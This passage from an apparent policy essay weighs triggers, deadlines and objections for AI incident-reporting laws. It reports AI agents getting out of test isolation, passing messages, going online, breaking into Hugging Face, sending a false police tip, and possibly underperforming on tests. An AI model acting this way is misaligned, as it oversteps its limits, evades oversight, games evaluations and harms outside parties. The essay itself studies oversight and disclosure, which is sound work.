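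Amodei prefers thresholds based on what a model can do. These track danger more closely, but they depend on good tests. According to the August 10 letter, OpenAI judged that a model lacked long-range autonomy without having a robust test for it. A model can also score below its real ability if testers give it too little time or too few tools, or if it recognises the test and holds back.

A trigger based on internal use would catch models that a company never sells. It would need careful wording, because OpenAI's agents first got onto the internet during training runs, which many people would not call "use". The content of the reports is also a problem, because California requires developers to send summaries of whatever internal risk assessments they make. A developer can therefore limit what it tells the state by assessing less.

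Incident triggers do not depend on a forecast, but they apply only after something has gone wrong and someone has noticed. They also depend heavily on how an incident is defined. The guidance from the three federal agencies has a better definition than any of the laws above. As Hoefer explains, it defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise limits its operator had set. The definition applies whether or not anyone outside the company was affected. The guidance also covers near misses, which are events that created a foreseeable risk of such an incident. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work in isolation, so the message-passing that staff saw in June would probably have counted as a control incident or a near miss.

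LawAI proposes similar changes to SB 53. Developers would have to report when a model gets around their controls or carries out a cyberattack by itself, whether or not harm results. The duty would apply to all of a developer's general-purpose models, including unreleased ones and those still in training. Developers would also need reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that a company could not avoid reporting incidents by failing to look for them.

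No single trigger for disclosure would have been reliable in 2026. A law could instead require a short risk summary when a model reaches a capability threshold or is used internally, and prompt notice when an incident occurs.

### The clocks applied to the June 27 alert

If a law had required OpenAI to report the alert of June 27, when its staff saw agents passing messages during a hacking test, a 72-hour deadline counted from that day would have fallen on June 30. A seven-day deadline would have fallen on July 4, and a 15-day deadline on July 12. All three dates come before Hugging Face's public notice of July 16, but only the first two come before July 11, when the agents began breaking into Hugging Face.

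The starting date matters more than the length of the clock, as the next table shows.

| When the clock starts | 72 hours | 7 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 26, when a team notices internet access | May 29 | June 2 | June 10 |
| June 27, the first alert | June 30 | July 4 | July 12 |
| July 5, when responders find that someone controls an internal service | July 8 | July 12 | July 20 |
| July 20, when OpenAI confirms its agents' role | July 23 | July 27 | August 4 |
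| Never, because the rule exempts tests | No report | No report | No report |

If the reporting period starts only when a company confirms an incident, every deadline falls after OpenAI's own announcement on July 21. Even the 72-hour rule would not have required a report before then, while a 15-day rule that started with the June alert would have produced one in the middle of the attack. Under Moran's bill, congressional leaders could have learned of the incident by July 6 if the period had started on June 27, but the deadline would have been July 29 if it had started on July 20.

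A rule that covered only released products or exempted testing would have missed far more, because all the intrusions that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July happened during tests. A developer may reasonably argue that it should not have to report every failure that stays inside the test environment, since tests exist to find failures safely. That argument no longer holds once an agent gets out or takes control of a system that was not part of the test.

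It is less certain that an early report would have prevented the attack. The on-call staff saw no need to stop the test in June, and they might have shown as little concern in a report. The agency receiving it would have had to ask how isolated agents could talk to one another and whether they could get online. It would have had 11 days to do so if the report had arrived on June 30, or a week if it had arrived on July 4.

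A reporting duty might have helped more inside OpenAI. Someone senior would normally have to approve a report to the government, and would probably first ask what other teams had seen. If OpenAI had filed a report by July 4, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident could have known about the agents' messages.

Anthropic's cases show the limits of any reporting deadline. Once the company had found its first three intrusions, a 72-hour deadline would have brought its disclosure forward by only three days, and the longer deadlines would not have brought it forward at all. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Hoefer reports that the company detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Nearly all of that delay came before detection, so a duty to monitor models would have helped far more than a shorter deadline.

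### Objections

A broad rule could produce too many reports. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill counts any deviation from an operator's rules as loss of control, so an agent that saved a file in the wrong folder might technically qualify. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts in August. If one in 100,000 contained a minor breach, a duty to report each one would have produced about 4,800 reports, making serious breaches hard to find. A law could instead require individual reports only when an agent leaves its test environment, enters someone else's system or takes control of a system it was not given, and quarterly counts of other breaches. Congress would receive the counts and the most serious reports.

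Even a narrower rule needs terms that people can apply. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compares the term "critical safety incident" with the trouble over a 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed that law, the incidents that companies must report still had no settled definition. This is a good reason to write the main triggers into the statute as observable events and let an agency add new ones later. For example, a trigger could be that an agent reached the internet, which is usually a question of fact, rather than that it increased the risk of a catastrophe, which is a matter of opinion.

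A company may also fear that a frank report will be used against it in court. The EU code partly addresses this by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI suggests going further by shielding companies that report from sanctions, as aviation regulators do. Protecting the underlying conduct as well as the report would be too generous, since victims of an intrusion by a company's AI system could then lose their claims because the company reported it promptly.

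Others object that rules entrench large companies, which can afford lawyers and compliance staff. SB 53's heavier duties apply only above $500 million in revenue, and the original FRONTIER Act tied its requirements to a developer's size. These exemptions protect competition, but they could also leave out a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply. Incident reporting rules could cover small companies too, because they cost almost nothing until something goes wrong. A small developer whose agent breaks into another company could reasonably be asked to write a two-page report. The objection is much stronger against licensing under the MONITOR Act than against a reporting rule, because a start-up that had to wait months for approval could run out of money.

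Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to control. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Sacks replied that the leading companies could go ahead without anyone's permission, according to Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*. The suspicion of capture has some basis. Anthropic says it already follows some of the practices it wants the law to require, so it would have less to change than its rivals. Evaluators who work inside a company for years may also come to share its view.

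But Amodei's plan would also let the government block Anthropic's own training runs, which a company seeking only an advantage would be unlikely to propose. Companies free to act alone have not so far made timely disclosures. The charge is a better argument for caution about who grants licences than for keeping incidents secret. A captured agency could quietly ignore a developer's report, but that would be harder if the developer also had to send it to the majority and minority leaders of two congressional committees on the same day.
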